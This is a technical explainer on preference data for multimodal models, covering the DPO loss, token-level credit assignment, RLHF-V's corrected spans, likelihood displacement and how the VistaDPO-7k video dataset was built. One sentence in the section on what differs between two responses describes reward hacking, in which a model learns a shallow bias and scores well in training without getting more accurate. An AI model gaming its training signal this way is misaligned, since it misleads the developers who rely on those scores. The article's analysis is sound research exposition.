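# Preference data for multimodal models that marks times, frames and image regions

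## What a preference pair is, and what a time or a box adds

Preference data records which of two outputs from a machine-learning model is better. For multimodal models, which handle images or video as well as text, a typical record holds a prompt, any picture or clip it refers to, and a preference pair, which consists of one output labelled chosen and another labelled rejected. Developers use these pairs late in training, once a model can already describe or produce pictures. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes this stage from earlier ones by its purpose, which is to teach a model which outputs to favour under human, factual, safety and task-specific criteria. Most preference data records only which output is better, but some also marks the seconds of a clip, the frames or the part of an image that bear on that judgement.

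### Models that answer and models that generate

A video-language model takes video and text as input and answers in text. *Factorized Learning for Temporally Grounded Video-Language Models* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design. A visual encoder turns each frame into one or more vectors, called visual tokens, and a text encoder turns the question into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model takes both and produces the answer one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. Even sixteen frames at 256 tokens each would put 4,096 visual tokens before the question.

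Generators turn text into images or video. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. To save computation, it usually works on a compressed version of the image, a grid of latent cells. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the grid as 64 by 64 for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 128 by 128 for its larger successor, SDXL. A video diffusion model applies the same procedure to a clip. The clips can look very good and still contain brief faults. *Spotlight* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) describes a clip from the generator Seedance in which a baby kangaroo hops out of a pouch that looks like fabric and then vanishes.

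Models that answer questions about images or video can hallucinate, which means that they state something the image or video does not support. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, counted both descriptions of absent things and wrong descriptions of present ones. Their human raters found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of responses from GPT-4V, a leading model at the time. Video allows more kinds of error. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distorted or Fabricated?*, separate distortion, where the footage exists but the response gets its order, length, count or characters wrong, from fabrication, where no footage supports the claim. For example, a response that says a person is standing up is a distortion if the clip shows the person sitting down, and a fabrication if the clip shows no change of posture. *CounterVid* (2026) uses the terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination for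 much the same division.

The problem persists in models newer than those of 2023. *TOC-Bench* (May 2026), which tests whether models keep track of objects over time, found that current models could often make yes-or-no judgements about events but were less reliable at counting repeated events or recovering their exact order. People scored consistently high on all ten of the test's dimensions.

### Where the two outputs come from

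The basic procedure is to sample two answers from a model and ask a person which is better. For video this is expensive because someone has to watch the clip, and *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) gives annotation cost as the reason large, high-quality preference sets for video understanding remain scarce. Its own dataset, VUP-35K, comes from a fully automated pipeline. Automatic verdicts call for some caution, though. The same paper tested reward models, which score outputs in place of people, and most of the open-source ones were less than 55% accurate on video preferences, where guessing between two answers would get 50%.

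Models can also both write the candidates and choose between them. In *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset* (2026), a captioning model writes 20 captions for one clip. A judge model then picks one preferred caption and up to three bad ones: those with the worst visual errors, the worst audio errors, and the worst errors in timing or in matching sound to picture. The judge compares the captions with a reference text without checking the clip itself, so a mistake in the reference text can affect its choices.

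Writing the rejected answer on purpose takes even less work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *VistaDPO* for VistaDPO-7k, a set of about 7,200 question-answer records. A language model expanded the records from existing video datasets, and annotators then marked them by hand. The question in one record is "What does the lady do after opening the bottle?" The chosen answer is that she "takes a sip directly from it". One rejected answer (the table answer) is that she puts the bottle back on the table without drinking, and the other (the glass answer) is that "she pours the contents into a glass".

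Each answer also has a flag named "is_in_video", which is true for the sip and table answers and false for the glass answer. The flag seems to follow a distinction that Huang and colleagues make between rejected answers that stay with the content of the video but get an action, an order or a place wrong, and rejected answers that have no connection to the video. It cannot mean that an answer is correct, because it is true for the table answer, which is wrong. The glass answer is a mild case of the second kind, since it keeps the lady and the drink and only adds a glass that is presumably not in the footage.

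### From a verdict to a loss

To train on a verdict one needs a formula that links it to numbers a model can change. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns every output a hidden score, its reward $r$, and makes the probability of a verdict depend on the difference between two rewards. Write $x$ for the prompt together with its video, $y_w$ for the chosen output and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

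$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward lead of 2 for the chosen output gives about 0.88.

Older methods first trained a separate model to estimate $r$ and then used reinforcement learning to raise it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed that detour, and its method goes by the initials DPO. The derivation starts from the goal of earning high reward without drifting far from a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. For the model that best meets this goal, the reward has a closed form:

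$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to output $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from it. The term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute but depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

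$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of output $y$, or lowered it if the value is negative.

An example with invented numbers shows how the loss behaves. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Huang and colleagues use, and the reference model gives the sip answer a log-probability of −20 and the glass answer −14. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. After some updates, the sip answer has risen to −18 and the glass answer has fallen to −17. The bracket is now $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, the logistic function gives 0.622, and the loss drops to about 0.474. The glass answer is still more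 likely, by a factor of about 2.7. The DPO loss depends on how the log-probabilities change relative to the reference model, so a falling loss does not by itself mean that the model would now produce the chosen answer.

The log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $y_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Only the totals enter the loss. The fall of 3 in the glass answer could come entirely from the word "glass", or from the harmless word "she", and the loss would be 0.474 either way.

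Diffusion models do not produce tokens whose log-probabilities can be added up, so they need a substitute for this sum. Diffusion-DPO, the image version of DPO, adds noise to both images of a pair and measures how well the model predicts that noise compared with the reference model. If the model's error relative to the reference is lower on the chosen image than on the rejected one, this is treated as a higher log-probability for the chosen image. The method again combines the errors of all latent cells into one number per image.

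The remaining problem is credit assignment, which means working out which parts of an output earned the verdict so that training changes those parts. A verdict on a pair is only one bit of information. The answers that Yu and colleagues collected averaged 64.4 words, a detailed caption can run to hundreds of tokens, and the visual input behind either may amount to thousands of image patches. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) observes that many methods for training multimodal models still give every generated token the same signal. For image generators, Xu and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One image may win only because its digits are legible, even though the two images also differ in background, pose and lighting, which the prompt doesn't mention. Diffusion-DPO spreads the verdict evenly over all 4,096 or 16,384 cells and all the noise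 levels, including the early steps that determine the layout long before any digits form.

### Times, frames, boxes and masks

A timestamp is a point in a video, usually given in seconds from the start. Two timestamps bound a video segment. *The Visual Bottleneck* (2026) uses Charades-STA, a dataset of indoor clips of about 30 seconds in which each description, such as "person opens refrigerator", comes with the start and end of the matching segment. A keyframe is a single frame chosen because it shows what matters for the question. A bounding box is a rectangle around an object or a flaw, given as position, width and height. A mask marks whether each pixel, or each latent cell, belongs to the region, so it can follow an irregular outline.

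The bottle record has three boxes, each tied to a timestamp. Rounded to one decimal, with positions and sizes in pixels, they are:

| Time (s) | x | y | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.34 | 420.3 | 244.8 | 105.7 | 87.6 |
| 14.56 | 419.1 | 152.4 | 75.6 | 88.8 |
| 15.78 | 318.2 | 271.2 | 68.4 | 110.4 |

If x and y give the upper left corner of each box and y grows downward, as is usual, the centre of the bottle rises by about 92 pixels between the first two boxes and drops by about 130 in the next 1.2 seconds. That movement would fit either taking a sip or lifting the bottle to pour, and the three rows aren't enough to tell which. But a viewer can use them to find the bottle in those frames and see what the lady does with it.

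### Evidence marks, error marks and stated locations

An annotation's purpose is what matters for training, but papers tend to describe all such annotations in the same few words. Huang and colleagues call the bottle boxes "grounding", and Zeng and colleagues use that word for time spans that their model outputs. The purpose isn't clear from the file format either, since a pair of timestamps looks the same whatever it is for.

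The bottle boxes and the refrigerator segments in Charades-STA are evidence marks, which show where one must look to judge an answer. They cannot mark a fault, because the video is the input and has nothing wrong with it. Training uses these marks to change what the model receives. For instance, Huang and colleagues cover the boxed object in a keyframe and compare the altered frame with the intact one, so that the probability of an answer comes to depend on the object being visible.

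A stated location is part of the model's answer. Zeng and colleagues' model can respond that "You capture the dog at 10s-15s and 50s-60s", and those spans can be right or wrong, so they need a probability too. The model scores each frame's similarity to the event from 0 to 1. The probability of a span is found by multiplying together the similarity of each frame inside it and one minus the similarity of each frame outside it. With four frames at 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the span covering frames two and three gets $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.52$, while the span covering frames three and four gets about 0.014. The logarithm of this product is added to the sum over text tokens, so an answer can be the rejected one in a pair because of its times, even if its wording is fine.

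Error marks show where the output itself is wrong, and their form depends on what the model produces. When a model generates images or video, the mark goes on the image or video. Annotators for Chinchure and colleagues marked the start and end time of each fault in a generated clip, and those for *GeneVA* (2025) could draw a box around a fault. When a model answers in text, the mark is a span of words in the response. Yu and colleagues had people correct the false words directly and gave the corrected words extra weight in the loss. This kind of error mark acts on the terms of the sum, on the output side of the formula, whereas an evidence mark acts on $x$.

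A record can hold both error marks and evidence. *ViRectify* (2025), a benchmark for correcting faulty reasoning about video, lists the wrong steps in each solution and, separately, the timestamps that serve as evidence for correcting them. The bottle record has only the evidence. An error mark on the glass answer would cover "pours the contents into a glass" and probably the opening words that deny she drank. On the table answer, it would cover nearly everything except "the bottle", the only thing the boxes enclose.

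## How a verdict on the whole response assigns credit, and how marked words change it

Yu and colleagues include a photograph of a small black dog watching a television that shows another dog. LLaVA-RLHF, a model trained on human rankings of whole responses, described the dog and the television but added two people, apparently invented. Suppose an annotator prefers a description that leaves the people out. DPO then lowers the probability of the whole first description, including the words about the dog as well as those about the people.

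### What the gradient does to each token

Training lowers the loss by moving the model's parameters $\theta$ a small step against the gradient. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the gradient of the DPO loss, and for a single pair the step is proportional to

$$\beta\, c\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big], \qquad c = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)$$

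where $\hat r$ is the DPO reward without the term that cancels. The first term in the bracket raises the probability of the chosen response, and the second lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $c$ is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. It starts at 0.5, and by the end of the earlier example of the sip and glass answers it has dropped to about 0.38. So $c$ sets how hard a pair pushes on the model, but there is only one $c$ for the whole pair.

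Like the log-probability of a response, its gradient is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta\, c\,\Big[\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log p(y_{w,i} \mid x, y_{w,<i}) - \sum_j \nabla_\theta \log p(y_{l,j} \mid x, y_{l,<j})\Big]$$

Every token of the chosen response has the coefficient $+\beta c$, and every token of the rejected response has $-\beta c$. In the rejected description, "dog" gets the same coefficient as "people". The resulting change still varies between tokens because the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to a token's own raw score is $1-p$. A word with probability 0.99 barely changes, while a word with probability 0.3 changes much more. But this variation depends on how predictable the word is, and an unusual true detail can be less predictable than a common false one.

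If both descriptions open with the same words, those words have the same log-probability in both sums, so the pushes on them cancel. After the first difference, the contexts no longer match, so a word that occurs in both responses contributes two different gradients, which cancel only in part. Two descriptions sampled independently may diverge within a few words. Over thousands of pairs, "dog" should appear about as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones, and the pushes on it should average out, but that takes a lot of data.

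### What differs between two responses

Yu and colleagues write the difference between a chosen and a rejected response as a sum of three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the real preference, here the absence of the invented people. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, any feature that correlates with chosen responses in the data although the annotators did not care about it, such as a favourite word. $Y_n$ is linguistic noise, such as the difference between "sits on a wooden floor" and "is sitting on floorboards". A model that learns $Y_s$ can score well in training without getting more accurate, which is a form of reward hacking. A lot of $Y_n$ in the data leads to no particular error, but the model needs more pairs to learn $Y_p$.

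People also find it hard to give a verdict when each response is right about some things and wrong about others. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs*, collected pairwise judgements on sets of three image descriptions. In about 14% of cases the human judgements were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4V's judgements were circular in about 11% of cases.

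### Correcting only the false words

Yu and colleagues replaced rankings with corrections. An annotator rewrites only the false text spans in a flawed response. The original becomes the rejected response and the corrected version the chosen one, so the wording, order and style stay the same everywhere else, which removes most of $Y_s$ and $Y_n$. The annotator also supplies the right answer, which a ranking may not contain. If two responses misread a clock, ranking them does not give the model the correct time.

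The dataset has about 1,400 prompts, with responses from Muffin, the model that Yu and colleagues set out to improve. Annotators corrected 2.65 spans per response on average. Of the corrections, 41.2% involved objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers. The rest involved attributes, actions and miscellaneous errors.

Ordinary DPO can train on these pairs as they are. Yu and colleagues went further and changed the score that enters the loss, a variant they call dense DPO. With $y_u$ for the unchanged tokens and $y_c$ for the corrected ones, the log-probability of a response becomes

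$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

The weight $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and the normaliser $N$ keeps longer responses from getting higher scores.

If a response has 64 tokens and nine of them belong to corrected spans, those nine carry 9/64, or 14%, of the weight in the ordinary sum. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5, so $N = 55 + 5 \times 9 = 100$, and the nine tokens now carry 45%. Each has a weight of 0.05, against 0.01 for an unchanged token. In the rejected response, the extra weight falls on the false words that the annotator replaced. Training still lowers the probability of the true words in that response, but only slightly, and it raises the probability of the same words in the chosen response.

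The normaliser has a small side effect when a correction changes the length. If the annotator replaces nine tokens with five, $N$ is 100 for the rejected response and 80 for the chosen one. The shared opening words then have a weight of 0.0125 in the chosen response and 0.01 in the rejected one, so their contributions no longer cancel exactly and training slightly raises their probability.

### The 2023 results

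Yu and colleagues tested the resulting model, RLHF-V, on two main measures of hallucination. Object HalBench checks the objects mentioned in detailed descriptions of photographs against a complete list of labels. The share of responses that mentioned at least one absent object fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2% for RLHF-V, a little below GPT-4V's 13.6%. On MHumanEval, where people marked the false spans in 146 responses, the share with any error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, still about ten points above GPT-4V's. GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per response as RLHF-V, so it had more chances to be wrong.

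The abstract reports a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate. This matches the relative drop in the share of MHumanEval responses with object errors, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. For errors of all types, the relative reduction is about 26%.

Not all of this came from preference data. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images with short human answers. Their ablation, which removes one component at a time, makes it possible to separate the effects. The figures are percentages of MHumanEval responses with an error of each type:

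| Training | Any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, unchanged | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| VQAv2 and corrected pairs, ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| VQAv2 and corrected pairs, dense DPO | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

VQAv2 alone accounts for half of the overall improvement, but for none of the improvement on objects. Training on the corrected pairs with ordinary DPO lowers the overall rate by another 7.6 points, or 11 responses out of 146. Weighting the corrected tokens lowers it by three more responses. The number of responses with position errors falls from 17 to 11, the number with counting errors rises from 17 to 21, and the number with object errors doesn't change. With so few responses, these effects are hard to distinguish from chance. MMHal-Bench also favours dense DPO, at 52.1% against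 54.2%, but the difference is two responses out of 96, and MHumanEval includes the same 96 questions. Yu and colleagues conclude that the weighting helps, and it may, but their evidence for the corrected pairs is much stronger.

They also trained on 2,200 rankings from LLaVA-RLHF instead of their own data. About 200 corrected responses were enough to match the hallucination rate from those rankings. This is encouraging, but the two datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as in the form of the feedback.

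### The same idea in text-only models

A cleaner comparison comes from text-only models. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, by CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), annotators both chose the better response in each pair and marked the spans they liked or disliked, with reasons. They marked 4.7 disliked spans per response on average. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time from left to right, and each version formed a preference pair with the version before it.

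Human judges compared the models, and CH-Wang and colleagues converted their verdicts into Elo ratings. The untrained model scored 1383, the model trained on ordinary rankings 1465, and the model trained on stepwise edits 1634. The lead of stepwise edits over rankings corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The larger number of pairs that stepwise editing yields from the same annotation explains little of this lead, since training on only 277 pairs, as many as the rankings provided, still gave 1620. The extra fine-tuning on finished rewrites that preceded the edit-based training doesn't explain the lead either, since that step alone gave 1377.

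Pairs of an original and its fully rewritten version reached 1612, and the stepwise pairs' advantage over them was not statistically significant. Pairs with only the first edit reached 1525. The result therefore does not show that smaller differences are always better, but it seems to matter that the edits cover all the faults, whether one at a time or all together.

Marking added little work in this study, presumably because annotators had to read both long responses in a pair carefully even when they only ranked them. They took 455 seconds per pair with the full procedure and 419 seconds with ranking alone.

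### When both probabilities fall

When CH-Wang and colleagues trained on the stepwise edits with ordinary DPO, the model sometimes degenerated catastrophically. Based on validation tests, they chose a different loss, APO-down, which is better suited to pairs of nearly identical responses. This is directly relevant to RLHF-V, whose chosen and rejected responses are also nearly identical.

The difference that DPO rewards can grow while both log-probabilities fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the name likelihood displacement for a fall in the log-probability of chosen responses while the loss improves. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After one small step,

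$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the step size times $\beta c$. The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$. Then the chosen log-probability changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. The difference between them has grown by $3C$, as the loss demands, and yet the good response has become less likely.

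Yuan and colleagues show, in simplified settings, that $g_w \cdot g_l$ increases as the responses share more tokens. They also cite Pal and colleagues (2024), who observed that chosen responses lost probability in datasets where few edits separated the two responses. To counter this, Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, a loss identical to DPO as long as the chosen response is more likely under the trained model than under the reference model. Once it becomes less likely, an extra term pushes its probability back up.

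The words that gain the lost probability also matter. Razin and colleagues trained small language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. They explain that the update favours words whose vectors in the model's output layer align with the vector of "No" minus the vector of "Never". Because the two words share much of their meaning, the subtraction can remove most of that shared meaning and leave a direction that other words, even opposite ones, may fit better.

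The same thing happened with longer answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts in their datasets, both responses in the pair were refusals. Displacement is harmless, however, if the probability goes to responses that mean the same as the chosen one.

Is shared wording really the cause? Razin and colleagues tested this by training on subsets of 512 pairs, sorted by how many edits separated the two responses. The number of edits did not predict displacement, and at almost every level the chosen responses gained probability. A measure based on the model's internal vectors did predict it. Write $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the vectors that the model computes at each position of the chosen and rejected response. The score, called CHES, is

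$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

and higher scores went with larger falls. If a correction changes a word or two, $H_l$ stays close to $H_w$ and the score should be near zero. If the annotator deletes a whole invented sentence, the rejected response is longer, and since these vectors mostly have positive products with one another, the score rises. On this reasoning, corrections that delete are riskier than corrections that substitute. Still, Razin and colleagues tested ordinary preference datasets rather than sets of minimal corrections, so their result does not clear corrected pairs of suspicion. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several papers that blame similar pairs, all with different measures of similarity.

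Multimodal models show related behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that the probabilities of better and worse responses fell together and that the model began to repeat words and phrases. Their responses came from models that differed in size or training, not from corrections, so the problem does not require near-identical wording. *ACPO* (2026) reports a milder case. Ordinary DPO on a vision-language model first raised the chosen reward, then let it sink to about +2 while the rejected reward fell to −25. If these rewards follow the usual DPO definition, +2 means that the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model, so this loss of earlier gains is not displacement in Razin and colleagues' sense. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on test data for text models.

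The most common fix is to add a term that rewards the chosen response directly. Zhang and colleagues did this for the best response in each set, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppressed the decline, although its experiments did not include a run without the term. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the extra term stopped the damage, but filtering the data by a length-adjusted CHES score worked better. The filter kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and the benefit disappeared once it kept more than 15%. Keeping 5% of RLHF-V's 1,400 human corrections would discard all but about 70, a serious loss because people wrote them by hand.

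Other proposals change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that a loss must meet a certain condition to resist displacement, but not that meeting it is enough. The paper also proposes a loss that meets the condition, called SquaredPO. Yuan and colleagues suggest masking some tokens, because the gradients of individual tokens can overlap little even when those of the whole responses overlap a lot. RLHF-V's weighting is a soft mask of this kind, since it shrinks the contribution of the shared words, so it might reduce displacement. However, Yu and colleagues introduced it for a different reason and report hallucination rates, not changes in the chosen log-probability. There is some reason to be sceptical of new losses, because *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original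 after correction for multiple comparisons.

The evidence on whether ordinary DPO works with corrected pairs is mixed. CH-Wang and colleagues found that it failed, but a model that Yu and colleagues trained with it came within three responses of their best model. The two studies differ in the number of edits per pair, the models and the training settings, and any of these could explain the different results.

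### Span and token losses since 2025

More recent methods mostly don't use a human corrector. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) has models find and correct hallucinations one sentence at a time to build preference pairs for multimodal models that write out their reasoning. This makes the task easier, so open-source models can do it more reliably. *TARS* (2025) instead addresses shallow bias during training. It perturbs tokens to make the preference task as hard as possible without changing the meaning, then trains the model on the perturbed version so that it relies less on frequent phrases as a shortcut.

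*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combines several losses in a method called OPPO. One resembles dense DPO, but a program picks the critical span by finding where the two responses diverge most. The loss's normaliser is the length of the response plus that of the span, which implies that tokens in the span count double. In the 64-token example, this would give the nine tokens 25% of the weight, compared with 45% in RLHF-V. Another loss limits, token by token, how far the model drifts from the reference model.

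Their ablation gives some support to the span loss. On LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the share of descriptions with an invented object was 11.3% before training and 4.3% after training with the full method. It was 7.0% without the span loss and 6.6% without the token loss. But removing both gave 5.7%, which is better than removing either one, so the differences don't directly measure how much each loss contributes and may be partly noise.

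RLHF-V's scores are no longer remarkable. When Yu and colleagues applied their approach to a stronger model, OmniLMM-12B, 4.5% of object mentions were false, compared with 7.5% for RLHF-V. Large improvements are also possible without marked words. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Fu, Xie and colleagues used ordinary DPO on whole responses but designed the rejected ones to contain typical hallucinations. For instance, they let the model continue a long caption past the point where it tends to stop describing the image accurately. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 51.2% to 16.6%. These studies use different images, prompts and judges, so their figures are not directly comparable with RLHF-V's 12.2%.

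Better starting models also leave less room for improvement. In Zou and colleagues' tests, OPPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's average hallucination rate from 49.8% to 33.5%. The newer Qwen2.5-VL started at 24.3% and fell to 23.7% with ordinary DPO and 22.3% with OPPO. But accuracy on KIE-HVQA, a test of reading text in images, dropped from 43.5% to 29.0% after ordinary DPO and to 31.6% after OPPO. Zou and colleagues suspect that training had weakened the model's ability to follow that test's long instructions.

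### Learning a correction without the image

A corrected span identifies the false claim but gives no position in the image. If an annotator deletes the two people from the description of the dog, the model can reduce its loss either by checking the photograph for people or by mentioning people less often when it describes living rooms.

Yu and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing how often models invented an object overall with how often they invented it in scenes where it is common, such as a person in a street. LLaVA-1.5's rate was 9.2 points higher in the typical scenes, and RLHF-V's was only 1.7 points higher. But RLHF-V's rates were low to begin with. In street scenes its rate doubled, from 2.3% to 4.6%, while LLaVA-1.5's rose by about a third, from 20.6% to 28.0%. By this relative measure, RLHF-V still relied on what usually appears together.

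Zou and colleagues tested the reliance on text more directly by measuring the gap in log-probability between accurate and hallucinated responses, with and without the image. Ordinary DPO widened the gap by 0.44 with the image and by 0.53 with text alone, so the model had learned to favour accurate responses at least as strongly without the image.

A model can also misread an image while looking in the right place. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, a model read the bus number 727 as 720 although its attention, the weighting it gives to different parts of the image, was concentrated on the right digits. OPPO therefore includes a loss that teaches the model to assign a higher probability to the correct answer when the relevant region is enlarged and a lower one when the image is degraded. Removing this loss raised the share of LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions with an invented object from 4.3%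 to 9.0%, a larger increase than removing the span loss caused. On another benchmark, AMBER, removing the span loss had the larger effect. The method uses the model's own attention to choose which region to enlarge. Zou and colleagues estimate that the attention peak was badly misplaced in about 5.4% of their training examples, so the method enlarged the wrong part of those images.

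## How a video dataset with times, keyframes and boxes is made

VistaDPO-7k, the source of the bottle record, includes the times and boxes that a corrected text span lacks. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 write the answers and people mark the videos. The dataset has 7,200 question-answer records on 3,878 videos, just under two per video.

### Fourteen sources and ten types of hallucination

The videos and the original questions come from the validation sets of 14 existing datasets. Developers keep a validation set out of training so that they can check a model on it. Some of these datasets (MSR-VTT, MSVD and ActivityNet-QA) share their names with benchmarks on which Huang and colleagues later tested their models. The original questions were yes-or-no, multiple-choice or about captions.

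Each record belongs to one of ten types, according to the hallucination that it should counter:

| Group | Type | Records | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Object | 1,200 | MSR-VTT, STAR, VATEX |
| Perception | Number | 500 | ActivityNet-QA, MSR-VTT, NExT-QA, VATEX |
| Perception | Location | 500 | MSR-VTT, NExT-QA, VATEX |
| Perception | Colour | 500 | ActivityNet-QA, CLEVRER, MSR-VTT, VATEX |
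| Perception | Static relation | 800 | ActivityNet-QA, MSR-VTT, VATEX |
| Perception | Text in the picture | 500 | RoadTextVQA, ViteVQA |
| Temporal | Action | 1,200 | MSR-VTT, MSVD, STAR, VATEX |
| Temporal | Dynamic attribute | 300 | TempCompass, Tomato |
| Temporal | Dynamic relation | 1,500 | MSR-VTT, NExT-QA, STAR, VATEX, VCGBench-Diverse |
| Temporal | Sequence | 200 | Video-MME, YouCook2 |

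The perceptual types add up to 4,000 records (56%) and the temporal types to 3,200 (44%). The paper's main text lists dynamic attributes, such as the speed or direction of a movement, under perception, but the appendix lists them under the temporal types. Only the appendix's grouping gives the percentages that the paper reports.

Only 200 records, under 3% of the total, concern the sequence of actions. That is few for a skill that a model can hardly learn from still images, and on which TOC-Bench found current models unreliable. The record types are also tied to particular sources. All the records on reading text come from two datasets, one of which is driving footage, so a model that improves on them may mostly be better at reading road signs.

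STAR contributes to three of the four largest types, but readers can't trace its videos through the reference that Huang and colleagues give, which is to a dataset of text dialogues without video. They presumably mean a video dataset with the same name.

### One correct answer and two wrong ones

GPT-4 received each original question and answer in a fixed template and returned three responses. The chosen response rephrases the correct answer. One rejected response fits the context but is wrong ("table" in the paper's example), and the other is unrelated to the video ("shopping cart"). The training loss gives the relevant but wrong response a weight of 0.7 and the unrelated one a weight of 0.3.

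In one of the printed records, the question is what a person poured into a container. The chosen answer is juice. The relevant wrong answer is the contents of a bag, and the unrelated wrong answer is that the person covered the container with an umbrella.

Huang and colleagues describe the template as a conversion of question-answer pairs and do not mention giving GPT-4 any frames. If GPT-4 worked from text alone, it had no information about what else was in the clip. This affects the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones. In another record, the question is what is on the left of a river, and the chosen answer is a tall tree that shades the bank. If the source answer was just "tree", GPT-4 made up the height and the shade, and ordinary DPO raises the probability of those details as well as of "tree".

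The two wrong answers in the river record are a fountain on the left and a bench on the opposite side. Both have an "is_in_video" flag of false, although the design calls for one of them to stay close to the video. The flag may be true only when the clip shows the thing the answer names, which would explain the flags of all nine answers in the bottle, juice and river records. The fountain would then be flagged false because the clip has no fountain, even though it answers the question more directly than the bench does. It is therefore unclear whether training code should treat the fountain as the relevant wrong answer, because of its position in the record, or as an unrelated one, because of its flag.

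The fountain's flag is also misspelled as "flase", which suggests that a person typed it, at least in the printed version. A program that expects "true" or "false" would have trouble reading it.

### Which frames and objects get a box

The manual work started with a list of the objects in the video. For each object, annotators marked the keyframes in which at least 30% of its contour appeared or disappeared. They also marked any other frames needed to answer the question, and drew a box around the object in each marked frame. The printed records store each box as five numbers $(t, x, y, w, h)$, giving the time in seconds, position, width and height.

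Suppose a dog walks in from the left. Annotators add a keyframe when about 30% of its outline is in the picture. When the dog leaves on the right, the rule, read literally, calls for another keyframe once 30% of the outline is gone, while most of the dog is still visible. The two keyframes therefore mark only roughly when the dog appears and leaves, and annotators have to judge the 30% by eye.

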